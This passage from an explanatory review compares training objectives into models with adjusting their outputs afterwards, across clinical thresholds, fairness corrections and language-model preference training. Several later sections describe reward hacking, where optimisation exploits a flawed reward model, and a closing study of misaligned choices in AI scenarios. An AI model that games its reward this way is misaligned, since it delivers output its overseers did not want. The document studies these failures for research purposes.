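This experiment suited simple messages unusually well because the specialists knew nothing useful that the AI didn't. Following the AI every time would have been right 82 percent of the time. In the fact-checking experiment, where people did add information, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that reducing the AI's output to three possible values worked about as well as showing the exact probability, but no better. AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations* describes experiments by Buçinca and Gajos in which people made more accurate decisions when the support adapted its form than when it always gave an answer with an explanation.

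These experiments show that designers can reduce the burden on users, and sometimes improve decisions, without retraining the model, so the burden alone is a weak reason to change the loss. None of the experiments compared a simple display with a model trained on a weighted loss, so they don't test Theorem 3 directly.

### Who sets the threshold

A recommendation moves a value judgement from the person who reads it to whoever chose the cut-off. It can also influence people in ways that the information it gives them doesn't explain. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a decision-maker who treats the recommendation as a default, with a penalty for departing from it, like a doctor who fears the consequences of deviating from recommended procedures. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a natural experiment to separate the effect of a recommendation from that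 of the prediction behind it. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, perhaps because they protected judges from blame.

Users who choose their own cut-off may choose a poor one. When Dreyfuss and Hoong asked the loan specialists for their preferred cut-off, many chose one above 50 percent, which would have cost them money. The radiologists' typical threshold of 33 percent would be far too high for a hospital that considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The company that supplies the model may also have its own interests. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) models a provider that shares the losses from mistakes with a user who can pay for a closer review. The provider designs its advice around when the user will request one, and may give the same advice for cases on opposite sides of the cut-off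 for immediate action.

The hospital is usually the best choice to set a common threshold, because it is responsible for both kinds of error and can consult doctors and patients about the trade-off. Doctors can still depart from the threshold when they have information that the model lacks.

A visible threshold makes this arrangement easier to check. Anyone who reads "treat above 1 percent" can work out that one miss counts as much as 99 false alarms. An auditor can apply a 2 percent threshold to last year's probabilities and count how many recommendations would have changed. The hospital can adopt the new threshold the same day.

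A weight inside a loss is harder to audit, even if the developer publishes it, because the cut-off the network applies also depends on regularization and training time. Finding that cut-off requires testing the network's outputs against real outcomes.

The threshold is informative only if the probabilities are calibrated. It is also easy to change without anyone noticing, so the hospital should log every change with a reason. The hospital should also record what doctors do after each recommendation, because a written threshold of 1 percent doesn't describe how patients are treated if doctors often overrule the recommendations.

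## Fairness requirements imposed during training or afterwards

Designers who want a system to treat groups of people equally can also either train the model under a fairness requirement or train it without one and adjust its decisions afterwards. This problem differs from weighing misses against false alarms because the harm from each error can be assessed separately, while fairness between groups depends on how the system treats many people. Autor and colleagues still see a similarity to their own result, since fairness researchers have often found it better to train without the requirement and adjust later. The evidence for this is strong for tables of survey data and weaker for images.

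### Equalized odds

Many of these comparisons use a criterion called equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed. A lender's decisions satisfy it if, once we know whether an applicant would repay, the applicant's group tells us nothing more about the decision. For yes-or-no decisions, two rates must be the same in every group:

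- the true positive rate, which is the share of people who would repay that get a loan
- the false positive rate, which is the share of people who would default that get a loan.

Overall approval rates can differ between groups under equalized odds. If 80 percent of one group and 60 percent of another would repay, a lender with perfect foresight approves exactly those people and satisfies equalized odds, but violates demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates. Equal opportunity, a weaker criterion than equalized odds, requires only equal true positive rates.

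### A threshold for each group

Hardt and colleagues' adjustment uses a trained model that scores each applicant, along with records of past applicants' scores, groups and outcomes.

1. For each group, try every threshold and note the two rates it produces. Plotted against each other, these pairs form the group's ROC curve.
2. Add the pairs that the lender can reach by choosing at random between two thresholds.
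3. Keep only the pairs that every group can reach.
4. Pick the pair with the lowest expected cost to the lender.
5. Give each group the threshold, or the random mix of two thresholds, that produces this pair.

Suppose the score is less accurate for group B than for group A. At the chosen threshold, the lender approves 60 percent of B's repayers and 20 percent of its defaulters. For group A, a strict threshold approves 40 percent of repayers and no defaulters, and a lenient one approves 80 percent of repayers and 40 percent of defaulters. If the lender approves everyone in group A above the strict threshold and flips a coin for those between the two, it also approves 60 percent of A's repayers and 20 percent of its defaulters.

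A single threshold might have approved 75 percent of group A's repayers while approving defaulters at the same 20 percent rate. The coin flips make decisions for group A less accurate than the score allows, so that its error rates match group B's. Equal opportunity doesn't need coin flips, because each group can reach the required true positive rate with its own threshold.

Hardt and colleagues estimated how much profit a lender would lose by meeting fairness requirements, using 301,536 credit scores from 2003, grouped by race. They assumed that the lender profits from lending to anyone with at least an 82 percent chance of not defaulting. Using one threshold for everybody earned 99.3 percent of the maximum profit, while equal opportunity earned 92.8 percent and equalized odds earned 80.2 percent.

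### A penalty in the loss

The alternative is to change what the model is trained on. Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models*, write the usual form as

training loss = prediction loss + λ × unfairness,

where λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for fairness. The unfairness term can be a gap between the groups' rates. In adversarial debiasing, a second model tries to guess each person's group from the first model's predictions, and the first model's loss rises when the guesses are good. Other methods set a limit on the gap and train the model within it.

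These methods are ex ante alignment under the retraining test, since changing λ requires training a new model. Group thresholds are ex post correction. If a regulator halves the permitted gap, the lender can recompute the thresholds from its existing scores without retraining the model.

### When thresholds are enough

Hardt and colleagues proved that imposing equalized odds after training is no worse than imposing it during training if the score is the true probability of repayment given everything known about the applicant, including their group. Any rule that satisfies equalized odds can be changed so that each applicant gets the decision it would make for a randomly chosen applicant from the same group with the same score. Both people are equally likely to repay, so each group's error rates stay the same. The new rule uses only the score and the group, so the lender could have built it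 after training.

Real scores only approximate the true probabilities, and a second theorem covers this case. It compares, for each group and outcome, the share of people above a threshold under the real score and under the true probability. If these shares never differ by more than *d*, the adjusted rule's expected loss exceeds that of the best fair rule by at most 2√2 × *d*, for losses between 0 and 1. An error of one percentage point would therefore add at most about 0.028 to the expected loss.

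Lenders may also accept a small gap between groups in return for better accuracy. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) shows that for criteria such as equal opportunity and demographic parity, every best trade-off comes from applying a separate threshold for each group to the true probability.

### The Woodworth counterexample

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) showed that correcting a predictor after training can fail badly. In a version of their example, half of all loan applicants would repay. The lender knows each applicant's group and whether their credit record is good or bad. Group 1 contains 95 percent of the repayers and 5 percent of the defaulters. In both groups, 90 percent of repayers and 10 percent of defaulters have a good record.

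| Group | Credit record | True probability of repaying | Most accurate label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | 99.4% | Repay |
| 1 | Bad | 67.9% | Repay |
| 0 | Good | 32.1% | Default |
| 0 | Bad | 0.6% | Default |

A classifier trained on zero-one loss outputs the labels in the last column, which repeat the applicant's group. It is wrong only 5 percent of the time, but it approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0. The correction can use only the label and the group, which here are the same information. To satisfy equalized odds, it has to ignore both and approve everyone, no one or a random share, so it is wrong half the time. A model trained under the constraint would approve everyone with a good record, which satisfies equalized odds and is wrong only 10 percent of the time.

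The failure disappears if the model outputs the true probabilities. With a threshold of 80 percent for group 1 and 20 percent for group 0, the lender then approves exactly the people with good records. Woodworth and colleagues acknowledge this and note that it holds for any strictly convex loss, such as squared error, as long as the model can learn any pattern.

The objection applies again if the model can use only one of the two inputs. Using the group gives the lowest squared error, so the model predicts 95 percent for everyone in group 1 and 5 percent for everyone in group 0. These probabilities are calibrated, but no threshold can recover the credit record from them. After correction, the squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.09 for a model trained under the constraint, which therefore uses the record. The same problem occurred in the three-patient example, where a model limited to two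 groups lost the distinction the hospital needed.

Woodworth and colleagues conclude that fairness must be imposed during training, but their procedure uses both approaches. It trains a classifier under an approximate constraint on half the data, then uses the other half to correct the remaining unfairness. They also prove that finding the best constrained classifier is computationally hard in general, so designers who train under the constraint often have to approximate it.

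### Undoing each method's correction

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested whether such failures occur in real data. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, covering 11 evaluation scenarios. The five main datasets came from a US census survey and each had 0.6 to 2.3 million rows, with tasks such as predicting income or employment. On each of these, they trained 50 versions of each of 20 methods. Four were ordinary methods, including neural networks and gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. The others altered the data or the training to make the model fairer.

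They argue that earlier comparisons had been unfair to group thresholds in two ways. Researchers usually set the thresholds to make error rates exactly equal, while the rival methods left a gap and kept more accuracy. Cruz and Hardt therefore wrote a program that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap. (In one of their examples, permitting a gap of 5 percentage points also removes the need for coin flips.)

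The other problem was that a rival method might look better only because its underlying scores were better. Unprocessing tests for this by taking a model trained for fairness, dropping the fairness requirement and choosing the group thresholds that make it as accurate as possible. This shows how good the model's scores are, and anyone can then adjust those scores to whatever gap between groups they want.

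For each dataset, Cruz and Hardt picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, regardless of fairness, and adjusted it to a range of fairness gaps. At every level of fairness, it matched or beat the accuracy of all 1,000 models trained on that dataset, within 95 percent confidence intervals.

This is very good evidence for adjusting afterwards, but it doesn't show that ordinary training always produces the best scores. On three of the five main datasets, the most accurate model came from a fairness method. Two of these models used a method that removes correlations with race from the data, and the third used a constraint during training. Cruz and Hardt think these methods helped by making the scores more accurate. They suggest extra computing as one possible reason, since some fairness methods take far longer to train. With 1,000 candidates, luck may also have affected which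 model came first.

Cruz and Hardt think gradient boosting gets close to the true probabilities on this kind of data, and Hardt and colleagues' theorem favours thresholds when a model does that. Cruz and Hardt didn't test images or text.

### Newer evidence

In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested fairness methods on images. They used over 10,000 GPU hours to tune methods on seven datasets, and found that many fairness methods didn't reliably beat well-tuned ordinary training. The table compares ordinary training with GapReg, which adds a loss term that penalizes differences between groups, and OxonFair, which adjusts each group's threshold after training. Higher is better throughout. Performance means accuracy for the first three datasets and AUC, a measure of how well the model ranks cases, for the two skin disease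 datasets.

| Dataset | Equalized odds: ordinary | Equalized odds: penalty | Equalized odds: thresholds | Performance: ordinary | Performance: penalty | Performance: thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 81.9 | 93.9 | 78.1 | 86.6 | 85.6 | 86.5 |
| UTKFace | 97.6 | 98.1 | 96.4 | 92.8 | 92.5 | 92.4 |
| Facet | 96.5 | 98.9 | 83.4 | 67.6 | 67.0 | 68.1 |
| HAM10000 | 86.8 | 98.2 | 99.3 | 88.4 | 85.0 | 88.5 |
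| Fitz17k | 94.9 | 95.5 | 99.3 | 89.7 | 89.6 | 89.6 |

The penalty made error rates more equal on all five datasets but lowered performance somewhat. The thresholds did better on the skin datasets and worse than ordinary training on the other three. Both results are hard to interpret. Tan and colleagues chose which version of each method to report by its performance in each group, not by equalized odds, so the thresholds may have been set for a different goal. Also, a system that diagnosed cancer in almost nobody would score nearly 100 on equalized odds without lowering its AUC, because AUC does not depend on the threshold.

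Some results on tabular data also favour training. On Adult, an old census dataset, *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports 83.3 percent accuracy for a training penalty and 80.3 percent for adjustment after training, at nearly the same equalized-odds gap. The penalized model also had a higher AUC, 90.2 against 84.4. Unprocessing the penalized model would show how much of its accuracy lead came from better scores.

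Other recent work supports adjustment after training. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) finds it the most reliable option when models are trained on synthetic data with noise added to protect privacy, although one of the three adjustment methods gave erratic results. Combining fairness training with later adjustment doesn't seem to help much. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026), the results of combining them generally fell between those of the two methods used alone.

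A correction can also change the predictions themselves, not only the thresholds. Eberhard and colleagues freeze an ordinary model and train a second one, which takes the applicant's features as input, to add a correction to each prediction. The second model's loss is the distance from the original predictions plus λ × unfairness. On three datasets, this gave about the same trade-off as adversarial debiasing. For linear regression with a convex penalty, they prove that penalizing unfairness during training and penalizing it in the correction give identical models. This is because a linear model's squared error equals the squared error of the best-fitting model plus the squared distance between their predictions, so penalizing distance from the original predictions has the same effect as penalizing distance from the true outcomes.

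Group thresholds don't always reduce disparities. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied a popular tool for setting them to eight evaluations, including lending, healthcare and criminal justice. When approval rates initially differed by more than 20 percentage points, the tool reduced the disparity in 9 of 14 cases. When they differed by less than 5 points, it increased it in 3 of 4. Each of the five failures on large gaps reversed when Narla either left out very small groups or fitted the thresholds on data that the model hadn't trained on. The tool also makes random choices, so some applicants' loans would depend on chance, and identical runs gave different results until Narla fixed the random seed.

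### When the group is unknown or off limits

To use group thresholds, a lender has to know each applicant's group and treat people with the same score differently because of it. Many lenders don't have this information, and some may not be allowed to use it. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) uses two terms from employment discrimination law. Treatment disparity means formally treating groups differently, and impact disparity means that their outcomes differ, even unintentionally. Group thresholds reduce impact disparity by introducing treatment disparity.

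Training under a fairness requirement lets a model use the group during training and ignore it when making decisions. This seems to avoid the problem, but Lipton and colleagues argue that the advantage is mostly an illusion. If other features are correlated with the group, the model treats the groups differently through those features, and generally gets a worse trade-off between accuracy and equal outcomes than it could by using the group directly. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) gives hair length as an example. A hiring model that gave credit for long hair might select more women, but it would also favour long-haired men and penalize short-haired women.

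Adjusting a classifier after training is still possible when people's groups aren't recorded, but it requires predicting each person's group. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) shows that the best fair classifier then corrects each person's threshold according to the probability that they belong to each group. If the correction is 10 points up for group A and 10 points down for group B, someone with a 70 percent chance of belonging to A and a 30 percent chance of belonging to B gets a threshold 4 points higher. *OxonFair* (2024) does something similar for neural networks by merging a classifier and a group predictor into one model. But a law against using an applicant's race may also prohibit using an estimate of it, and people whose group the model predicts wrongly get a correction meant for another group.

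## Language models: preference training and selection among outputs

A base language model assigns a probability to every possible output for a prompt. Its training loss is log loss on the next piece of text, so it learns what people are likely to write, whether or not it is helpful. Developers can then train the model to favour outputs that people prefer, or leave it unchanged and use those preferences to select among its outputs.

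The contraction theorem doesn't cover this choice, because it compares sets of posteriors with the same average, whereas preference training aims to raise the average quality of the outputs. Gans therefore gives separate theorems for language models.

### Scoring outputs

Both approaches need a way to score outputs. In the usual method, people look at two outputs for the same prompt and say which they prefer, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. If the reward model gives the outputs scores of *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

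1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))).

A lead of one point means a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points means 88 percent. The training loss is log loss on these probabilities. A reward model is therefore an ordinary predictor of human preference, trained on a strictly proper loss.

### The RLHF objective and its solution

RLHF trains the language model to maximize

average reward − λ × KL(π‖π₀),

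where π₀ is the base model and π is the trained one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over the trained model's outputs. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text that people judged, where the reward model is most reliable. A small λ lets training move further from the base model in pursuit of reward.

For a single prompt, the best model has a simple formula. Let *r*(*z*) be the reward for output *z*, and define

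π\*(*z*) = π₀(*z*) × e^(*r*(*z*)/λ) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the sum of π₀(*z*) × e^(*r*(*z*)/λ) over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

*r*(*z*) = λ log(π\*(*z*)/π₀(*z*)) + λ log *Z*.

If we substitute this for the reward in the objective, the base probabilities cancel and leave

λ log *Z* − λ × KL(π‖π\*).

Training can't change λ log *Z*. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the solution. Gans derives this solution with a Lagrange multiplier and calls it an exponential tilt of the base model. Real training only approximates π\*, because the network is limited and developers stop before reaching the optimum.

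### Reaching a similar result by selection

Best-of-*n* selection draws *n* outputs from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose a model has three possible outputs, with the probabilities and rewards below.

| Output | Base probability | Reward | Trained with λ = 1 | Best of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 17.9% | 6.3% |
| B | 30% | 1 | 29.2% | 34.7% |
| C | 20% | 2 | 52.9% | 59.0% |
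| Average reward | 0.70 | | 1.35 | 1.53 |

The trained model's probabilities come from multiplying each base probability by e^(*r*), which gives 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478, and dividing each result by their total, 2.793. Best of 4 returns A only if all four draws are A, which has a probability of 0.5⁴. It returns C unless all four draws are A or B, which has a probability of 0.8⁴.

Best of 4 moves further from the base model than training at λ = 1, with a divergence of 0.56 against 0.32. Training at λ = 0.75 would give the same average reward as best of 4 with a slightly smaller divergence, 0.53, because the tilt reaches any given average reward with the least divergence possible.

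The size of the rewards also affects the trained model, whereas best-of-*n* uses only their ranking. If C's reward were 10 instead of 2, the trained model would produce C more than 99.9 percent of the time, but best of 4 would still return it 59 percent of the time. Best-of-*n* can't multiply any output's probability by more than *n*.

Rejection sampling can reproduce the trained model's probabilities exactly without changing any parameters. The program draws an output and keeps it with probability e^((*r* − highest possible reward)/λ). Otherwise, it draws again. At λ = 1, it always keeps C, keeps B 37 percent of the time and keeps A 14 percent of the time, so it needs an average of 2.6 draws to produce an output.

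Soft best-of-*n* approximates the tilt by drawing *n* outputs and picking one at random, with probability proportional to e^(*r*/λ). *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used the same weights on 8,192 outputs per prompt as a stand-in for an ideally trained model. Reward-guided sampling scores partial outputs and continues only the promising ones. This can save computation, but it requires a scorer that works on unfinished text.

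### What each approach costs

Preference training takes a lot of compute up front, but the trained model then generates only one output per answer. Best-of-*n* generates and scores *n* outputs for every answer. Suppose training takes as much compute as generating 30 million outputs. Best-of-4 generates three extra outputs per answer, so if scoring takes little compute, training uses less compute overall after about 10 million answers. A popular chatbot could produce that many in a day, while a hospital that summarizes 1,000 records a day would need about 27 years.

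Selection also needs many draws when good outputs are rare. If the base model produces the right answer once in 1,000 draws, best-of-*n* needs 693 draws for an even chance of including it. The divergence of best-of-*n* from the base model is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* when no two draws tie, so it is 5.9 at 1,000 draws and only 10 at 60,000. Training can move much further from the base model, although reinforcement learning also learns from sampled outputs and may never sample a very rare one.

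Gans describes RLHF as moving this search from deployment into training. He accepts that training can be better when there is only enough time or computing power for a few draws.

### Fixed and changing objectives

Gans's Theorem 4 covers a fixed, correct objective. It assumes that the reward is the true probability that an output is acceptable, and that the deployer never loses from having more acceptable outputs. Under these assumptions, the trained model is at least as good as the base model at any λ. The tilt multiplies each output's probability by a factor that rises with quality, so it can't lower the chance of exceeding any given quality.

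But this theorem compares training to making no adjustment, so it doesn't show that training beats selection. In the three-output example, best of 4 scored higher than training at λ = 1.

Theorem 5 covers objectives that vary between users. Each output has scores on several criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and the training reward adds up these scores with fixed weights. Some users weight the criteria differently, so a different output is best for them. If λ is small enough, the trained model does worse on average than a system that picks the best output for each user. Gans calls this shortfall a capability tax.

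The system that wins in this theorem is unrealistically good because it knows every user's weights, measures every criterion without error and chooses from everything the base model could produce. It would do just as well choosing from the trained model's outputs, because the tilt never reduces a probability to zero. The theorem therefore compares perfect selection with no selection, so it provides little evidence about whether to build preferences into the training loss or apply them to the outputs.

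The comparison is fairer when each model gets four draws. The table uses outputs A, B and C again and adds a new user, whose rewards for them are 2, 1 and 0. Training used only the original user's rewards, while each best-of-4 selection uses the rewards of the user who will receive the output.

| Model | Original user, one draw | Original user, best of 4 | New user, one draw | New user, best of 4 |
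|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.70 | 1.53 | 1.30 | 1.94 |
| Trained, λ = 1 | 1.35 | 1.95 | 0.65 | 1.47 |
| Trained, λ = 0.25 | 1.97 | 2.00 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

Gans's conclusion holds in this test when training is heavy. At λ = 0.25, the model almost never produces the output the new user wants, so four draws hardly help. At λ = 1, selection recovers most of the loss. For the original user, though, one draw from the heavily trained model is better than four from the base model.

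Developers can also train a model without fixing one set of weights, by rewarding it for following the preferences each user states in the prompt. One model could then serve both users. The theorem applies to preferences that the prompt leaves out or that the developer changes later.

Many deployed systems also use a classifier that estimates the probability *q* that an output is acceptable. This is the hospital's problem again, with a score and a threshold. In Gans's example, showing a good output is worth 1, showing a bad one costs *c*, and generating another costs *d*. The system should show the output when

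*q* ≥ (*c* − *d*) / (1 + *c*).

With *c* = 9 and *d* = 0.5, the threshold is 85 percent.

### When the reward is wrong

Reward models make mistakes, and both training and selection favour outputs whose rewards are too high. Gans's Proposition 6 describes this by writing the reward as

α × true quality + (1 − α) × a spurious feature,

where the spurious feature might be a confident tone. The tilt then raises the probability of outputs with that feature as well as good ones, and a smaller λ strengthens both effects.

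In Gans's example, α is 0.6 and the base model has three outputs. The good and mediocre outputs each have a probability of 49 percent, with true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The bad output has a probability of 2 percent and a quality of 0.4, but it has so much of the spurious feature that its reward is the highest, at 0.64, compared with 0.62 for the good output and 0.48 for the mediocre one. Gans shows that extreme training always leads to the bad output. The table shows the steps in between, for both training and best-of-*n*.

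| Training | True quality | Selection | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.743 | One draw | 0.743 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.824 | Best of 4 | 0.844 |
| λ = 0.04 | 0.861 | Best of 16 | 0.762 |
| λ = 0.01 | 0.784 | Best of 100 | 0.466 |
| λ = 0.005 | 0.555 | Best of 1,000 | 0.400 |

A flawed reward helps at first, because it usually ranks the good output above the mediocre one. With stronger optimization, both methods favor the bad output. Once *n* reaches 19, best-of-*n* does worse than a single draw, so leaving the model's parameters unchanged does not protect against a wrong reward.

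Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall. Human judgements are expensive, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and trained smaller ones on its choices. They then optimized a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked the true reward. With *d* as the square root of the divergence, the curves were close to

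best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*),

where α and β here are fitted constants. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and all the gain is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to *n* = 60,000.

Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-*n* for the same gain, so a safe divergence for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the true reward against the smaller model's reward, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak true reward. The KL penalty acted like stopping the training early. It didn't improve the true reward at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

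The fall requires errors that aren't just random noise, such as large overestimates of the quality of unusual outputs. If the reward were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing outputs with higher rewards would still raise the average quality, though more slowly than the reward.

### Recent work on best-of-*n*

Developers can easily miss rare overestimates when they test a reward model on typical outputs. Suppose the reward is 10 points too high for an output that the base model produces once in 10,000 draws. The overestimate adds only 0.01 to the mean squared error. Best-of-4 sampling would draw this output for about one in 2,500 prompts, but best-of-10,000 sampling would draw it for 63 percent of prompts.

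Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that, in the worst case, no selection method can guarantee a shortfall in true reward below ¼√(*C*ε²). Here ε² is the reward model's mean squared error, and *C*, the coverage, measures how rare the ideal outputs are under the base model. If the ideal is a single output with a base probability of 1 percent, *C* is 100. With an ε² of 0.01, the limit is then 0.25. A better reward model or a better base model would lower this limit, but drawing more outputs would not.

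They also proved that best-of-*n* gets worse once *n* is too large, and designed an alternative that doesn't. It uses rejection sampling with a penalty that grows faster than KL as an output's probability rises above its base level. On grade-school maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-*n* rose and then fell as *n* increased, while the new method's accuracy levelled off. The developer still has to choose the strength of the penalty.

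*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) formally defines reward hacking. It occurs if, beyond some threshold of selection pressure, the true reward falls below its value at the threshold while the reward model's score and the divergence keep rising. The definition also covers soft best-of-*n*.

How well best-of-*n* performs also depends on the measure. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge methods by win rate, which is how often people would prefer the selected output in a comparison. This measure is closer to the data reward models are trained on. Best-of-*n* can still suffer from reward hacking under it, but they prove that a simple variant removes the problem and has the best possible statistical performance. Earlier alternatives to best-of-*n* are suboptimal for win rate.

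More preference data allows more optimization, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues proved that in a simplified model the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log *M* and *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted divergence. A developer should therefore let *K* grow in line with log *M*. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log *M*), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40 percent.

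The tests used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and smaller reward models trained on its choices. For the smallest, √(log *M*) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak reward for best-of-*n* and 99.1 percent for the exponential tilt. Plain log *M* fit almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain. The similar results for the two methods suggest that the amount of preference data limits both. However, the tests reweighted existing outputs and didn't train a language model.

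Selection makes a wrong reward easier to deal with. A company that notices reward hacking can reduce *n* or replace the reward model the same day, whereas a company that has trained the preferences into its model has to revert to an earlier version or retrain. Gans suggests a larger λ for developers who have to train, since that limits both reward hacking and the loss of flexibility.

### Losses modelled on human utility

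Developers can also train on preferences without a separate reward model. At the solution to the RLHF objective, each reward equals λ log(π/π₀) plus a constant for the prompt. The constant cancels when two outputs for the same prompt are compared. Direct preference optimization (Rafailov et al., 2023) substitutes this expression for the reward in the formula for human choices and trains the language model on log loss.

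Leaving out the reward model doesn't prevent over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward and found that the curve describing over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods without a reward model. Correcting for output length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

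Ethayarajh and colleagues went further in 2024 by building a theory of human utility into the loss. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. They also become less sensitive to changes further from that point. The new loss, Kahneman-Tversky optimization or KTO, needs only a verdict of good or bad on each output instead of a comparison. The value of an example is

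good output: *w*₁ × σ(β(*r* − *r*₀))

bad output: *w*₀ × σ(β(*r*₀ − *r*)),

where *r* is the implied reward log(π/π₀), *r*₀ is a reference point based on the model's current divergence, and β is a scale. The S-shaped function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) flattens out in both directions. Training maximizes the average value.

The weights *w*₁ and *w*₀ are class weights, so a company that hates bad outputs can raise *w*₀.

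KTO also weights mistakes differently from log loss. With β = 1, the slope of σ is 0.25 at the reference point but only 0.0066 five units away, so an output that the model gets badly wrong has about a thirty-eighth of the influence of a borderline one. Under log loss, the worst mistakes have the most influence. KTO's weighting helps if the extreme cases are mislabelled, but it can stop the model from learning difficult cases.

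Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat methods that train on comparisons, for models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. This is weak evidence for putting a form of human utility in the loss, because they assumed the shape of the utility function rather than measuring it for the people concerned, and KTO's tolerance of bad labels could explain part of its success. They also concluded that no loss of this kind is best in every setting.

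In a 2025 follow-up paper, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh added prospect theory's account of how people misjudge probabilities. Their modified losses let models trained on existing data match models trained on freshly generated outputs, which take more resources to use. None of this work compares KTO with a base model that has a good selector.

### Preferences in pretraining

Developers can introduce preferences even earlier, during pretraining. This is also ex ante alignment, so comparing it with later fine-tuning mostly shows when to train on preferences rather than whether to.

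Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested building preferences into pretraining on models with 124 million parameters. Their best method, conditional training, puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of the training text, based on an automatic score. The model learns from all the text, and users then prompt it with the "good" marker. The average toxicity score of the outputs fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

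Fine-tuning an ordinary model on the same kind of feedback was less effective. In a test of how much personal information the models produced, the score was 0.0013 with conditional training throughout, 0.0018 when the feedback covered only the last half of training, and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth. But the models that started earlier also got more feedback, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of an early start from that of more data.

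Conditional training is weaker evidence for preference-weighted losses than it seems. The model learns to tell good text from bad by minimizing plain log loss on text and markers, and the preference for good text enters when someone chooses the marker at generation time. Korbak and colleagues also tried multiplying the loss on each segment by e^(reward/β), which is much closer to class weighting. This worked less well than conditional training, reducing undesirable text only slightly and making the models less capable.

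In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) worked with 1.7-billion-parameter models. They rewrote harmful web text to explain the harm, and added examples of refusals and moral education. Before any fine-tuning, an ordinary model complied with 44 percent of harmful requests and the safety-pretrained one with 11 percent. Ordinary safety training then brought both rates close to zero, so safety pretraining seemed to make no difference.

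The difference came back after further training on harmless maths problems. The ordinary model then complied with 38.8 percent of harmful requests, compared with 20.0 percent for the model trained on the changed data. A model trained with the harmful text removed but not replaced complied with even more, 43.8 percent, perhaps because it never learned to recognize such material.

The lowest figure, about 8 percent, came from combining training with selection. Maini and colleagues inserted a warning tag into harmful text during pretraining, which taught the model to associate the tag with such text. When the model writes, a program looks at several possible continuations and drops the half most likely to lead to the tag. When they introduced the tag only in fine-tuning, the figure was still about 30 percent.

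The best time to introduce safety interventions during pretraining can depend on how the model's outputs will be generated. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) started the same interventions after 0, 20 or 60 percent of pretraining. With ordinary sampling, starting at 20 to 60 percent often gave the most robust models. Starting immediately worked better when a program steered the outputs towards safety.

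Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed the text about AI in models' training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (pieces of text). For some models, about 1 percent of the data was added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well or badly. They then tested whether each model chose an aligned or a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before fine-tuning.

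| Training text | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

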